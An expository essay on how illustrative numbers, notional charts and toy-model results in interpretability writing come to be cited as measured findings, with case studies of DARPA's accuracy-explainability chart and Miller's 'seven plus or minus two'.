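# How illustrative results come to be cited as findings in interpretability writing

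## Illustrative results, measured results and how one is taken for the other

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then classified animals in front of snow as wolves. They had picked the photographs by hand to produce this fault, so that they could test whether people could detect it.

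An *illustrative result* is a number, chart or example made to explain an idea. A *measured result* comes from observing or testing a stated system by a stated method. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside machine-learning models and how to explain their outputs. Its papers, tutorials and textbooks use made-up numbers, sketched charts, experiments with a planted effect and very small artificial models, and later texts sometimes cite these as though somebody had measured them on real systems. For example, someone who hears only that a classifier mistook snow for wolves will probably think researchers found the error in a working system.

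### What interpretability researchers study

The models are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers design a training process that adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good enough, instead of writing the steps by hand. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. The arithmetic runs in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes on a new one. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The parameters are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with each input.

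Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that also contains attention heads. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, the head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with another token's key to get a score, divides the score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, writes this operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where softmax converts the scores into weights.

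Some attention heads seem to have an identifiable function. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads in the language model BERT that link verbs to their direct objects and nouns to their determiners, with accuracies above 75 percent, a figure taken from the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Sharkey and colleagues caution that heads, like individual neurons (single positions in a layer's list), often respond to several unrelated things, and that attention patterns can mislead the people who interpret them.

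Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally. Many take a feature to be a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that grows stronger when more of the property is present. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition. Naseem and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) both tie the word to concepts that people can interpret, which leaves it unclear what to call something that a model represents but no human has a concept for.

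*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the work of reverse-engineering a network into taking it apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Until it is tested, a description is only a hypothesis. The paper says that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field. A claim can therefore be stated too confidently in the paper that introduces it, before anyone else has cited it.

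### Six kinds of source

The clearest case of an illustrative result is a number invented to show how a calculation works. An author might write, "Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons." A reader can check the arithmetic but learns nothing about any model.

A notional chart is one whose points the author placed by judgement, without data. It is good evidence of what the author believed at the time, which may be useful if the author is experienced. But the distances on the chart don't measure anything, and if another author draws the curve differently, there is no dataset to show which version is right.

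In a staged demonstration, experimenters run a real experiment on an effect they built in on purpose. They observed that the snow classifier relied on snow, which shows that a classifier can have this fault. The demonstration is also a fair test of whether a person or a tool can spot the fault, but it cannot show how common the fault is in classifiers that were not deliberately given it.

A toy model is a small, simplified system for studying one effect, and a toy-model result is likewise a measurement, but only of the toy model. Sharkey and colleagues describe work in which Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The result is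 strong evidence about that network and evidence that training can produce such a mechanism, but it doesn't show how a large language model adds.

Another kind of number is a setting, which the researcher chooses before the experiment begins. In a different experiment in the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues limited each explanation to six words and each participant to six documents. These limits reflect what they thought practical. Settings are easy to misquote as results because they appear in the same paragraphs and look the same.

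A hedged finding is a measured result on a real system, stated with its limits. A *hedge* is any word or clause that limits a claim, such as "may", "in small models" or "notional". Some hedges look fussy but contain most of a claim's content. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people what certain directions in BERT's activations stood for, the answers changed dramatically with the dataset that supplied the example sentences. A claim about what one of those directions means is therefore a claim about both the direction and a dataset, and the evidence no longer supports it if the dataset is left out.

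### How a claim hardens

In *Laboratory Life*, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a laboratory that worked on brain hormones and sorted the statements in its papers into five types. Type 1 is a conjecture, of the sort people put at the end of an article or say in private. Type 2 is a claim whose wording draws attention to the state of the evidence ("there is some evidence that"). Type 3 reports a relationship along with its source ("so-and-so reported that A affects B"). Type 4 is the bare textbook assertion, "A affects B". Type 5 is knowledge so settled that insiders build on it without mentioning it.

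Scientists move statements along this scale by adding or deleting the words around them. Latour and Woolgar traced the citations of one of the laboratory's papers, on whether a synthetic substance suppresses growth hormone in rats. It was cited 62 times in about three years. In 31 of those citations, the citing paper used the conclusion as a fact in its introduction. Four papers confirmed it with new data and one raised doubts. Most of the repetition therefore came without a new test. This does not show that anybody was wrong, and claims should be stated with more certainty when other people confirm them. Latour and Woolgar also warn against judging a statement's certainty from its grammar alone, because a reference can make the statement look better supported or remind the reader that it is only what somebody found.

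Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, had described a similar path in the 1930s, but his stages were kinds of publication rather than kinds of sentence. *Scientific Images as Circulating Ideas* (Mößner, 2016) sets out his account. A claim starts in a journal article, cautiously worded and tied to one researcher's methods, and specialists argue about it. A handbook's compiler then selects from articles that contradict one another and arranges the pieces into a system, where the claim appears to belong to the whole field. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, Fleck wrote, "The textbook changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact." Popular science writers go further. They leave out the disputes, prefer pictures, and write "it is a fact that" where the article had "it seems that".

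Popular images can also influence experts, because future scientists first meet a subject through popular books. This matters for a field that teaches with diagrams. Fleck's example is a health poster on which a sick man coughs out bacilli shaped like little devils, and Mößner explains how such a picture can end up shaping the expert's idea of disease as an attack. She only partly agrees with Fleck, who held that no scientific image is neutral, because she thinks observation constrains what people can draw. Only her narrower point matters here, that experts can lose sight of what somebody once left out for simplicity.

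Citation drift is the change in a claim's content or certainty as later texts cite it or copy one another. The table shows this happening to one sentence. The claim, the figure and all the texts are invented.

| Where it appears | The invented sentence | What has gone | Latour and Woolgar's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Suppose that about a third of the attention heads in a small model track punctuation. | | none |
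| End of an article | Perhaps about a third of the attention heads in a small model track punctuation. | "Suppose" | 1 |
| Later article | There is some evidence that about a third of the attention heads in a small model track punctuation. | "Perhaps" | 2 |
| Review | Researchers have reported that about a third of the attention heads in language models track punctuation. | "in a small model" | 3 |
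| Textbook | About a third of the attention heads in a language model track punctuation. | the reporting researchers | 4 |
| Engineering proposal | Removing a third of the heads should cost the model only its punctuation. | the claim itself, now a silent premise | 5 |

Each author stays fairly close to the one before, and none of them has to be dishonest. The tutorial's invented number starts below conjecture, off the scale entirely, because nobody asserted it, yet it still reaches the top. Dropping "perhaps" makes a claim sound more certain, whereas dropping "in a small model" extends it to systems that nobody examined. Latour and Woolgar's types track changes in certainty much better than changes in scope.

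Naseem's survey contains a real but mild example. Early on, Naseem writes that recent work "suggests" that certain layers of a transformer act as memories for factual associations. Later, citing the same two papers, Naseem writes that research "has localized where factual knowledge is stored". Surveys have to be brief, and nothing indicates that Naseem meant to claim more the second time, but a reader who reads only the later passage gets the firmer claim.

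Neither Fleck nor Latour and Woolgar studied machine learning, and they describe a mechanism without estimating how often it operates. Finding out how often authors misstate their sources requires counting cases.

### The case for illustrations

Illustrations are still worth using, because a beginner can follow a three-neuron network with round numbers but not a real one. Toy models also allow research that large models do not. Someone who sets a tiny network's parameters by hand knows the correct explanation of it in advance and can check whether an interpretability tool recovers it. Sharkey and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues tested a tool on a simple model of a known algorithm in 2023.

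The usual objection to studying small models is that they differ from large ones. The essay *the pea the mouse and the llm* grants that some phenomena appear only at scale, but defends small networks as the place to study questions such as whether separate training runs arrive at the same mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues see the value of such work but worry that relying on toy models will favor methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

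Philosophers of science have had the same worry about models in physics and economics. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) ask whether extremely simple, highly idealised models are anything more than "mathematized science fiction". Much of their answer depends on whether the model is based on a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun and one planet ignores every other body in the solar system, but the modeller can use Newtonian mechanics to add the others back, so the model can explain how the planet actually moves.

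Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has no such theory behind it. Two groups of agents start at random places on a grid, and an agent moves when fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbours share its colour. Segregated blocks soon form. Reutlinger and colleagues say the model provides "how-possibly" understanding because it shows that segregation can arise among people without strongly racist attitudes, but it does not establish why Chicago is segregated. Such models can also be useful for teaching and lead to better models. They describe a toy economy whose agents exchange all their money whenever they meet, which inspired a version with savings that fits income data more closely. More realistic models can be harder to understand, though. A simulation of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents is far more lifelike than Schelling's grid, but they doubt that any researcher can grasp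 it. Páez likewise argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that toy models can help people understand possible configurations of a system without mapping it accurately.

Interpretability's toy networks are probably closer to Schelling's model than to Newton's, since Sharkey and colleagues find that theories of why neural networks generalise have yet to give interpretability researchers much they can use. A toy network resembles a large model more than a dot on Schelling's grid resembles a resident of Chicago, because both networks are trained. But without a theory of what changes with size, researchers can use a toy network to show only that a mechanism is possible, and they still have to look for that mechanism in the large model.

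### Four questions for a suspect claim

1. What did the original author claim, and from which kind of source?
2. What does the later author claim? Answering this means reading both texts, because complaints about misquotation drift as well.
3. Which hedge disappeared between them?
4. What have measurements shown?

The last question needs a separate answer, regardless of the answers to the other three, because an author may drop every hedge and still be right if someone has since made the measurement that the original lacked.

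## The chart showing that accurate models are hard to explain

In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked researchers to propose ways of making AI systems easier to explain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides for a briefing of applicants, summed up the problem in a chart with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. On the chart, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, scores high on accuracy and low on explainability. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, do the reverse.

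The slide lists fifteen names, including random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), support vector machines, Bayesian belief nets and Markov models. Some names are families of methods, and others are members of those families. For instance, the slide lists "ensemble methods" and random forests separately, although a random forest is an ensemble method. Neither axis has units or a scale, and the slide names no dataset. Gunning, who managed the programme, marked the chart as notional with the words "Explainability (notional)".

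The chart was reasonable for its purpose. Gunning wanted applicants to know that DARPA would pay for methods that are easier to explain and still perform well, and a sketch can show that goal without data. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals from the day before, makes the same point in words. It describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and says that "often" the best-performing methods are the least explainable. The passage cites no measurements, but it does qualify the claim with "often". The chart has no such qualifier, and its smooth arrangement of points makes the relationship look like a rule.

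### Copies with and without the label

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a later set of slides, renamed the vertical axis "Learning Performance" and kept the word "notional". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), a magazine article, calls the figure "a notional graph" in the body text, but the word appears in neither the figure nor its caption, so anyone who copies the figure from the article copies it without the warning. The article also made one part of the claim more cautious, changing "there is" a tension to "there seems to be" one, and another part bolder, changing the description of the most explainable methods from "less accurate" to "the least accurate".

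The chart's best-known critic is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduced it under a caption that calls it "fictional". She objects that it was "not generated by any data" and that its axes have no specific meaning. It appears to show the results of running several algorithms on one dataset, but nobody can tell which algorithms or dataset. She also questions whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018. An experimenter could manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy fell, but nobody would do that when working on a real problem.

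Rudin also thinks a fixed dataset is the wrong test. Analysts usually check their results, fix the mistakes they find in the data and retrain, and they can find more mistakes if they understand the model. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. The team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they had few terms. This is one project, and Rudin has a strong view, but it shows how interpretability can increase accuracy.

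Another of Rudin's examples is weaker because it offers little evidence about whether complicated models predict better. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age, sex and prior offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people would probably find it interpretable if its owner published it.

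Rudin is right that the chart has no data behind it, but she doesn't mention that Gunning had labelled it notional. She also appears to attribute it to the wrong document. She says it comes from DARPA's call for proposals, which has six captioned figures, none of them the chart. The two documents are easy to confuse because Gunning's slides follow the outline of the call, and the chart sits under a heading, "Explainable Models", that appears in both.

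Other authors have drawn similar rankings. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) lists seven works that contain one and merges the rankings into one drawing. Linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, is at the explainable end, followed by decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles and deep neural networks. Herm and colleagues call such rankings hypothetical in the text and say that nobody has validated them with real data or with users, although researchers commonly cite them to motivate their work. The caption of the merged drawing does not include this warning.

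Herm and colleagues also find that the seven works largely agree. Some of that agreement seems to come from counting one chart twice, because their list includes both Gunning's 2019 article and the journal version of Rudin's paper. They name Rudin among those who use such rankings as a motivation, so a reader who knew her paper only from that citation would think she supports the idea she calls a myth. Elsewhere in the same article, they report her position correctly.

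The quantity on the vertical axis has also changed over time. According to Herm and colleagues, the comparison began in statistics, where a 2013 textbook by James and colleagues set interpretability against *flexibility*, roughly the range of patterns a method can fit. Later authors replaced flexibility with accuracy. More flexible methods are often more accurate, but a very flexible method can fit the noise in its training data and then predict badly.

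The claim also appears without a chart. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), says that some fields prefer a type of interpretable model despite its "acknowledged misperforming behavior" compared with more complex models. This is close to Latour and Woolgar's type 4, the bare textbook assertion, except that "acknowledged" suggests everyone already agrees.

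*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) has the most careful redrawing of the chart. It adds a third axis for development time and puts the word "idealized" in the caption, where someone copying the chart is likely to keep it. But it has a different problem, because it marks explainability from 0 to 100 percent and it is hard to say what 40 percent explainability would be.

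### Accuracy on tabular data

The chart was drawn without data, so it is not evidence either way about whether accuracy and explainability conflict. Researchers have mostly tested the question on *tabular data*, which consists of rows and columns of named quantities such as age or blood pressure.

The usual interpretable contender is the generalised additive model (GAM), the type that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had in mind. It predicts with a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

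f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A person can plot each curve and read off, for example, how much being 60 years old adds to a predicted risk. But the effect of one input cannot depend on another. In an invented example, an alarm should sound when exactly one of two doors is open. With 0 for a closed door and 1 for an open one, the totals f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1) must be low to keep the alarm silent, and the totals f₁(0) + f₂(1) and f₁(1) + f₂(0) must be high to sound it. But the two low totals add up to the same amount as the two high ones, so no choice of curves works.

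Newer versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs. A pair term solves the alarm problem, and people can still plot it. Interactions among many inputs are harder to include without losing simplicity, and according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs give up performance for interpretability on datasets where such interactions dominate. So there can be a trade-off in principle, but it matters in practice only to the extent that real data resemble the alarm example.

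Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven commonly used models in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes what appears to be the same benchmark, with ten datasets for sorting cases into two classes and ten for predicting a number. Two of the seven commonly used models, linear or logistic regression and decision trees, are themselves interpretable. The other five were random forests, two neural networks, and XGBoost and CatBoost, which build many trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Including XGBoost and CatBoost makes the test demanding, because methods of this kind generally beat deep networks on tabular data. The finding means that the black boxes were not consistently more accurate, but it does not rule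 out gaps in accuracy on particular datasets.

A broader systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), covers 143 papers and 430 datasets and finds that neither type of model consistently performs better on the usual measures. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though their advantage shrank over time. These results are hard to reconcile with "acknowledged misperforming behavior", at least when the more complex model is a neural network.

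*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known public collection of datasets. That may be enough for someone who wants an understandable model, but someone whose profits depend on the last few percent will see a trade-off.

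Interpretable methods also differ from one another, which a chart can't show if it puts them all in a single region. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the dominant methods were explainable boosting machines (a kind of GAM) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train, a difference the chart has no axis for.

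These comparisons may also become outdated quickly. According to Codesota's benchmark-tracking page *Tabular Machine Learning*, a transformer pretrained on about 100 million synthetic datasets, TabPFN v2, outperformed every baseline in 2025 on tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. *Rethinking GA2Ms* doesn't list it among the competing models, so a GAM that performs about as well as XGBoost could still do worse than TabPFN v2.

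### Which models users find explainable

Explainability is harder to measure than accuracy. Rudin says that it depends on the field and that no all-purpose definition is possible. For structured data, though, she often measures it by counting a model's terms, reasoning that people can handle at most seven items, plus or minus two, at once. Herm and colleagues measured it by asking users.

They used two medical datasets. One had 13 facts about each of 303 patients, some of whom had heart disease. The other had 3,762 brain scans, and the task was to say whether each showed a tumour. They trained the five types of model from their merged drawing on both datasets and measured accuracy by cross-validation, dividing the data into fifteen parts and testing a model on each part after training it on the rest. Then 201 participants, recruited as medical students, rated how well each model explained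 a prediction by its own natural means, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). About half saw the heart models and the rest saw the brain models.

| Model | Heart: accuracy (%) | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy (%) | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4 | 4 | 44.5 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9 | 6 | 58.0 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3 | 3.5 | 65.7 | 3 |
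| Random forest | 77.5 | 5 | 66.0 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4 | 2 | 89.5 | 2 |

The old rankings predict accuracy fairly well, with the neural network first and linear regression last on both datasets. They predict explainability less well, since linear regression should be the easiest model to explain but participants preferred both kinds of tree model. Herm and colleagues see three groups instead of the curve in the drawings: trees and forests at the top, linear regression and support vector machines in the middle, and neural networks at the bottom.

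On the heart data, only linear regression differed significantly from the other models in accuracy. The other four may still differ from one another, because with 303 patients a real gap of ten percentage points can fail to reach significance. On the brain scans, the neural network was more than 23 points ahead of the next best model, but some of the other models were very weak. About 55 percent of the scans showed no tumour, so always answering "no tumour" would have been ten points more accurate than the linear regression.

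The ratings record only how good an explanation seemed. Herm and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models or made better decisions. Participants also did not see all 100 trees in each random forest, which probably made the forests look simpler than they are. An earlier conference paper by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), which used four datasets, also found a much less gradual trade-off than the usual drawings suggest and concluded that recommendations for one application do not carry over to another.

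In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues added explanations to the neural network for brain scans and asked 98 people to rate them. With no explanation, the median rating was again 2. It rose to 6 both when the researchers highlighted the areas of the scan that mattered to the prediction and when they showed similar scans with the network's predictions for them. The network and its accuracy stayed the same, so on Gunning's chart it would have moved straight towards the explainable end, which is what DARPA wanted. Rudin would object that such an explanation comes from a separate procedure and may not match what the network computes. People might then rate a misleading explanation highly.

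### Images and text

Crook and colleagues reject both the view that the trade-off is a simple fact and the view that it does not exist. They cite *It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 study of public-policy data by Bell and colleagues, to argue that the reality is more complicated. They examine the modest claim that, for *some* real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable. Rudin disputes the belief that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, so both sides could be right, depending on the task.

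Crook and colleagues draw their main evidence from the history of image recognition and language processing. For decades researchers designed features for these tasks by hand or derived them with general-purpose algorithms, and the results were not good enough. Networks that learned their own features then did far better. Crook and colleagues infer that such tasks depend on patterns too numerous and subtle for people to write down, even though almost everyone can recognise a face or follow a sentence. The decades of failure make it less likely that a simple model could do these tasks well, though they don't prove it impossible.

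Rudin's reply relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are almost equally accurate on a task. If the set is large, she expects at least one model in it to be simple. Crook and colleagues answer that she has not shown that these sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a decision tree becomes hard to understand once it is big enough, and that finding a simple model could take an impractical amount of time even if one exists.

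Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, cites several techniques that make deep networks for computer vision substantially more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. If these deep networks count as interpretable, the gap for images may be small or absent. If a model counts only when a person can follow it from input to answer, as with a short decision tree, one would expect a large gap like the one on the brain scans.

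Crook and colleagues also think Rudin's comparison treats effort unfairly. She allows experts plenty of time to refine an interpretable model's features, but does not consider how well they could explain a black box if they spent as long reverse-engineering it. Crook and colleagues therefore include a time axis in their own chart. With more time, a team may be able to improve both performance and explainability, but for any fixed amount of time it still has to choose between them.

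## The claim that people can handle seven items, plus or minus two

Rudin, who pointed out that DARPA's chart had no data behind it, relies on a doubtful number in the same paper. She justifies counting a model's terms by saying that "humans can handle at most 7±2 cognitive entities at once", and cites George Miller's 1956 article and Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010). Neither supports this claim well. Miller suspected that the sevens he had collected were a coincidence, and Cowan puts the limit at three to five items.

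The number has little influence on how Rudin builds models. Her methods look for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of terms)

where λ is the accuracy she would give up to remove one term. If λ is 0.01, a term has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Nothing in the formula stops at seven, and two models that she presents as examples have three rules and five terms. She also says that counting terms makes no sense for the pixels of an image. The models could therefore be perfectly good even if her psychological reason for preferring them is wrong.

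Other researchers cite Miller for a weaker claim. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) and its successor, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) by Lage and colleagues, cite him only for the idea that explanations "should obey some kind of capacity limit". Both add that experiments are needed to find out how long an explanation can be.

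Papers that set a firm limit use different numbers. *VLG-CBM* (2024) describes an image classifier that scores a list of named concepts and then decides from those scores. The paper reports accuracy at five concepts per decision, a number chosen so that users could inspect all of them "without much effort". *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016) bases its limit on consultation with clinicians. Their existing scoring systems had 8 to 15 rules on average, each with one or two features, so the paper allows fewer than 20 features. Both limits are design choices, but the second reflects what the intended users already worked with.

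### What Miller measured

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) brought together two main bodies of evidence. The first came from experiments in which people judged one stimulus at a time on a single scale. In one, listeners heard tones of different pitch and gave each a number. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more.

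Miller expressed the results in bits, where *b* bits are enough to choose among 2ᵇ equally likely alternatives. However many tones the experimenter used, the listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to identify roughly six pitches. People could distinguish about four levels of saltiness, five of loudness, and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line. Across all the scales, the average was 2.6 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Miller converted the average to about 6.5 categories (2²·⁶ is closer to 6) and the range within one standard deviation of it to between 4 and 10 categories, which is wider than "plus or minus two".

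This limit applies only to stimuli that differ in one respect. When tones varied in six ways at once, listeners could distinguish about 150 kinds, and Miller noted that people can recognise any of several hundred faces. The limit is therefore weak evidence of how many different features a person can consider in a model.

The second body of evidence concerned *immediate memory span*, the longest list that someone can repeat back straight after hearing it. Miller first guessed that the number of bits limited memory too. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so someone who can repeat seven of them is holding about 23 bits. A word chosen at random from a thousand carries about 10 bits, so the same person should manage only two or three words. When Hayes ran the experiment, people managed about five words, and only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. The limit was mostly on the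 number of items, and hardly at all on how much information each one carried.

Miller called these items *chunks*, meaning groups that a person has learned to treat as one familiar unit. For example, few people could repeat 101000100111001110 after hearing it once, but someone who has practised reading binary digits in threes, with 000 as 0, 001 as 1 and so on up to 111 as 7, has to remember only 504716. The psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in schemes like this until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. *The Legend of the Magical Number Seven*, by Cowan, Morey and Chen, describes a later experiment in which a runner learned to repeat about 80 decimal digits by turning them into running times and other familiar numbers. He could still remember only about seven letters or words.

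The size of a chunk therefore depends on the person, which makes it hard to apply any such limit to a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give "neurological disorder" as a unit that could stand for a collection of diseases. A neurologist might treat the term as one item, while someone else would need the diseases listed. They also ask whether people can handle as many prototypes (whole example cases) as single features, since a prototype can contain much more information.

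### How the two sevens met

Miller wrote that it would be "a fundamental mistake" to think that judgement and memory had the same limit, since the number of bits limited judgement and the number of chunks limited memory. People shown a brief flash of dots reported the number without error up to five or six, but he suspected that the resemblance between this third limit and the other two was also accidental. At the end of the article, he withheld judgement on whether all these sevens had a deeper meaning, but suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

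*The Miller's Tale*, a profile of Miller from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that when he was invited to give a talk, he had two unrelated projects and thought neither was worth an hour. All he could find in common between them was the number seven, so he decided, "I'll pretend that I was studying the number seven." Even after explaining this, the profile states as a finding in the next paragraph that Miller "demonstrated that short-term memory is limited to between five and nine items".

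Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, called Miller's number "probably a rhetorical device". *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) prints emails from January 2000 in which Miller made similar remarks to Cowan. Miller wrote that he had commented on his own article only occasionally, when someone who apparently hadn't read it had over-generalised its conclusions. He had put its fame down to the "amusing idea of putting a confidence interval around a magical number". He also said he had known in 1954 that one kind of memory span was only about four, but was "stuck with 7 because of the absolute judgment results". Miller was recalling events from more than 40 years earlier, but his remarks fit the caution in the original article.

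Cowan is less sure than Miller that the resemblance is accidental. When people judge a series of tones, for instance, the previous few tones influence their answers, so a task that seems to involve one stimulus may also involve remembering a short list. He thinks Miller's joke about coincidence discouraged psychologists from investigating such connections.

### Cowan's four chunks

Cowan's own estimate is about four chunks, with averages between three and five. It holds only when the items are familiar and unrelated to each other, and when people cannot combine them into larger chunks. Experimenters can prevent this by showing a display too briefly for grouping, or by having participants keep repeating one word so that they cannot silently rehearse a list. Without such precautions people often do better, which would explain why an ordinary memory test gives seven.

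Cowan and colleagues describe an experiment that controlled chunking rather than preventing it. Participants learned pairs of words, such as *brick* and *hat*, and then tried to recall lists of eight words. They recalled more words the more often they had practised the pairs, but the number of chunks they recalled stayed at about three and a half, if a learned pair counts as one chunk. People also remember about three and a half coloured squares from a brief display, and can usually follow no more than four moving objects.

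Psychologists still disagree about the limit. Some think time matters more than the number of items, and others think each task has its own limit. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that people given longer lists mixed up the words within a list but very rarely chose words from outside it. He concluded that the limit applies to the links between words and their positions, not to the words themselves. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and also found a limit on words in the experiment that reused the same words across trials. Some psychologists still defend seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four-unit model with a seven-unit model by Pascual-Leone.

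Replacing seven with four would not correct Rudin's sentence. Cowan excludes tasks in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can look again and refill their memory. Someone using a printed scoring sheet can also look again. They may still have to keep a running total in mind, or remember one rule while reading another, but they do not have to memorise the sheet. The number of terms a person can use must therefore depend on the task and the layout as well as on memory, and researchers have to measure it with people who are using models.

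### Experiments with people using models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) argues that interpretability can't be measured directly, but that researchers can change a model's size or hide its workings and then measure what people do. Across its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how it combined them or only its predictions.

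People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, which supports Rudin's general preference for small models, but they did not follow the model's advice more closely. Seeing the workings also made people *worse* at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A designer who wants users to catch errors therefore cannot assume that a model is suitable because users can predict its output.

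This design could not reveal a threshold at seven. The result would look much the same whether performance fell a little with every added feature or dropped suddenly at the third. Eight is also within 7±2, so by that rule many participants should have been able to handle both models. To find a threshold, researchers would have to test many sizes from two to beyond eight and look for a sudden drop.

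Lage and colleagues varied the kind of complexity as well as the amount. Participants used sets of rules about invented situations, such as an alien's meals, to work out the system's answer, check an answer it suggested, and decide whether a change to the input would make that answer right or wrong. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did, and the pattern was similar across tasks and subjects. If explanations of equal length can differ in difficulty, limiting length alone does not reliably keep them easy to use.

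The researchers call these new concepts "cognitive chunks", but Miller's chunks save effort because people have already learned them. A participant who has just read a definition still has to remember what the term means. A designer who shortens an explanation by inventing terms may therefore make it harder to use.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites newer evidence from explanations of image classifiers. It reports that a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended at most 32 concepts per explanation. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and of the sizes tested, a maximum of 8 gave the highest accuracy. Eight is close to seven, but it is the optimum only if shorter explanations did worse. The 2026 paper still describes eight or fewer as the range "previously identified as optimal for human accuracy", and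 counts it as an advantage of its own method that most of its explanations fall within that range.

None of these experiments supports a threshold at seven, though they give designers some reason to keep models small. Rudin has another argument for small models that does not depend on memory. She supposes that people make a mistake 1 percent of the time when entering each of the 130 or more factors in COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. If the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake, compared with about 7 percent of forms with seven entries. The 1 percent is an illustrative assumption, but the shorter form would be less likely to contain a mistake at any error rate between zero and 100 percent.

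## The classifier that saw snow instead of wolves, and the story of the tank detector

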